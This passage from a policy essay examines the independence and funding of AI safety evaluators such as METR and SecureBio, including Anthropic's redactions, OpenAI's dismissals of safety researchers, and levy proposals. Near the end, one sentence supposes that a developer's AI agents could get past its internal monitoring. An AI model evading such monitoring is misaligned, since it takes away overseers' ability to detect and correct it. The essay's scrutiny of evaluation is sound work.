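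Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools in large businesses. According to NPR, the companies' press releases about the evaluation work didn't address the possible conflict. Nobody has shown that it has affected Faculty's findings, but Arthur Andersen had the same combination of roles at Enron. Anthropic could reduce the concern by publishing what it pays Accenture for each kind of work.

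Anthropic's earlier policy proposals relied on developers to hire their evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 framework that would require the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. That legal duty would guarantee evaluators some work, but a developer that disliked one evaluator's report could still hire another the next year.

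### METR takes donations and free access

METR, the non-profit that examined the attack on Hugging Face, refuses payment from AI companies, and CNBC reports that it took no money from OpenAI for that work. It lists foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI.

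Donations to METR have grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. In October of that year, METR announced about $17 million from a single group of donors (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). On August 14, 2026, it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months (*Updates*). Donors often spread a commitment over several years, so METR's yearly income may be well below $71 million.

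METR does accept free use of the companies' models, including some that they haven't released. If 30 of its researchers each used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher ($2,400 a day at list prices), they would use $18 million worth in 250 working days, more than all the contributions METR received in 2024. The real figure could be higher or lower, but buying this access would be expensive, and METR couldn't buy access to unreleased models without the developers' consent.

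METR has disclosed that its use of unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Refusing cash therefore removes only part of the developers' influence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly told CNBC that an auditor has to worry about how an unfavourable report will affect its future business.

Developers can also limit a report by allowing little time for it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can almost dictate terms because they "have all the bargaining power". Funding the evaluation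 through a levy would not have given SecureBio more time.

### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

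The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC. It does not specify who pays the evaluators, how much access they get or whom they report to. A company could meet the pledge by paying a friendly consultant for a week, or by letting a non-profit that is critical of it work in its offices for a year.

Anthropic has created three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

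| Level | What evaluators can see | Whether they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | Yes, but Anthropic can redact some details |
| Third, including METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as the second level |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

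These terms are much better than an ordinary client would give an auditor it could silence. But Anthropic chose METR, and SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor, so the comparison would fit better if a law gave evaluators the right to stay.

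### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

After about 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded in its assessment of November 5, 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

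Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, and that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them.

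McCandlish's argument is plausible, since a list of what makes AI research faster would be useful to any competitor. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could make the same argument, and readers can't tell which motive explains the redactions. The redactions at least didn't stop METR from publishing its main conclusion, which drew attention to the speed of Anthropic's progress just before the company sold shares to the public.

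A government agency or another evaluator could help by reading the full report under a confidentiality agreement and stating publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. This would be similar to the repeat visits in Gujarat, but it would take more staff time, and the field has little to spare.

### OpenAI and the three researchers

Evaluators also learn from talking to a developer's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can talk to them. In October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

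Korbak and Balesni said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this account and says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

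The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs rules for sharing confidential information, even with trusted evaluators, and employees can break those rules with good intentions. But if staff believe they could be fired for talking to METR, evaluators will learn less from them, whoever pays the evaluators' salaries. NDTV reports that METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would also protect both sides.

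### METR's friends and donors

METR doesn't take money from the AI companies, so its critics mostly object to its social and charitable connections. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) points out that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has spent heavily on studying the dangers of AI. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. SE Gyges argues that ordinary accounting rules would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

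Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a wider pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Using a test from METR's own policy, he considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks people would be suspicious if oil or tobacco companies had similar links to the organisations checking them.

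In a more specific accusation that spread widely in September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares indirectly help to fund METR through two charities, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, names neither charity.

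METR answers such criticism by pointing to its policy of reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Its rules have become stricter. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction.

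METR's published work also gives some evidence of independence. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the evidence given did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk in question was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the criticism. One review can't rule out subtler bias, such as a habit of looking for some problems and not others.

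Donors' interests could bias a report for or against Anthropic. A donor who owned Anthropic shares might prefer a reassuring report, while one who feared AI might prefer an alarming one. Having many donors reduces this bias only if they don't all want the same thing.

### Rules for conflicts of interest

Better disclosure would address some of the criticism. AEF-1, the standard that calls for at least 20 days of testing, includes a checklist of conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist covers an evaluator's current work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "no". METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its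 disclosures as his source, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would not have learned of them.

The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Evaluators could easily disclose ties from that period, but banning everyone who had them would exclude many qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A ban on discussing jobs with the company during an assessment and for some months afterwards would exclude far fewer people and remove the most obvious temptation.

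An evaluator may also have financial ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. OpenAI announced in November that the interpretability company Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor in that position might gain from a harsh report about a rival, and a rule aimed only at leniency would not cover that conflict of interest.

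### What governments spend

Public institutes could avoid relying on donors or developers' fees, but most have small budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest, reported funding of about £66 million a year in 2025. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 fiscal year. Canada announced C$50 million for its institute over five years, and the European AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for outside help with technical safety questions. By comparison, OpenAI probably used about $7 million worth of computing just to search its own logs after the Hugging Face attack.

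Donors fund some evaluations intended to support government enforcement. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, the European AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it is responsible for. Founders Pledge lists a $500,000 grant to the non-profit FAR.AI for evaluations that the office's outside partners would use. Donor funding gets the tests built sooner, but a government that relies on it can lose part of its enforcement work when a donor changes priorities.

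An evaluation paid for with public money may not be published. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting the most capable models before release, and that only selected companies would know the details. A government has good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for making a weapon. But if it also keeps the method secret, outsiders can't judge whether a model passed because it is safe or because the government was in a hurry to approve it.

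According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei's November proposals would have government agencies or authorised third parties do the outside testing. Embedded evaluators would be legally entitled to the kind of access that Anthropic now gives METR voluntarily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports independent audits of developers' risk reports but asks who would carry them out and decide whether a report was good enough. He also thinks that developers currently give less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

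Federal licensing of independent verification organisations, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be another way to choose who may do the work, but licensing alone wouldn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient licensed organisation. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports licensing, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep their revenue.

### What a levy would raise

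A levy could produce a large evaluation budget at little cost to developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $68 million from one company, five times the contributions METR received in 2024. If Anthropic passed the whole levy on to its customers, one with a $10,000 bill would pay another $10.

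Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. The contribution would grow with the pace of development, even at a company with little revenue. But a developer that rents computing has less capital spending than one that builds its own data centres, so the levy would need to cover rented computing too. A levy on revenue is simpler to calculate, but it would miss a company that trained a dangerous model and sold nothing.

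Under one proposal, an independent non-profit would run a fund, choose the assessors and pay them. AI companies and civil society groups could advise the non-profit. Assessors would switch to assessing a different company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

The plan's weakest point is that it starts with voluntary contributions from companies. Suppose five developers each pay in $68 million, for a total of $340 million. If one of them threatens to leave after a bad report, the fund could lose 20% of its income, and its managers might choose a gentler evaluator next time. A compulsory levy like the one on listed American companies would remove that threat, although the law would still have to guarantee the evaluators access.

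### Whether money or staff is the tighter limit

Barnes, METR's chief executive, has given different accounts of whether money limits its hiring. In her earlier post, she wrote that fundraising limited recruiting to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. She later told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A public institute on ordinary civil-service pay would struggle to compete with those salaries.

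Embedding evaluators inside AI developers takes many staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and six of them now work inside Anthropic. Putting six people inside each of five developers would take 30, leaving fewer than 20 for all its other work, including research and investigating the next incident.

If the supply of skilled evaluators grows slowly, a levy might mostly raise their pay. Suppose 50 people can do this work, and each costs $1 million a year, including computing and support. A levy adds $68 million to the $50 million that employers already spend on them, but only ten more people qualify in the first year. If employers spend all $118 million, the average cost per person rises to almost $2 million, and the amount of evaluation rises by only a fifth.

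Routine testing can grow faster. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Testing a model on legal or financial tasks takes skill, but probably not the rare kind needed to judge whether a developer's agents could get past the developer's internal monitoring.

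A shortage of staff currently seems to limit that deeper work more than a shortage of money does. Money matters more over several years, because high pay can attract researchers who would otherwise join a developer, and steady funding can persuade an evaluator to train beginners. Part of a levy would therefore be well spent on training and on writing up tests clearly enough for less experienced people to repeat them.
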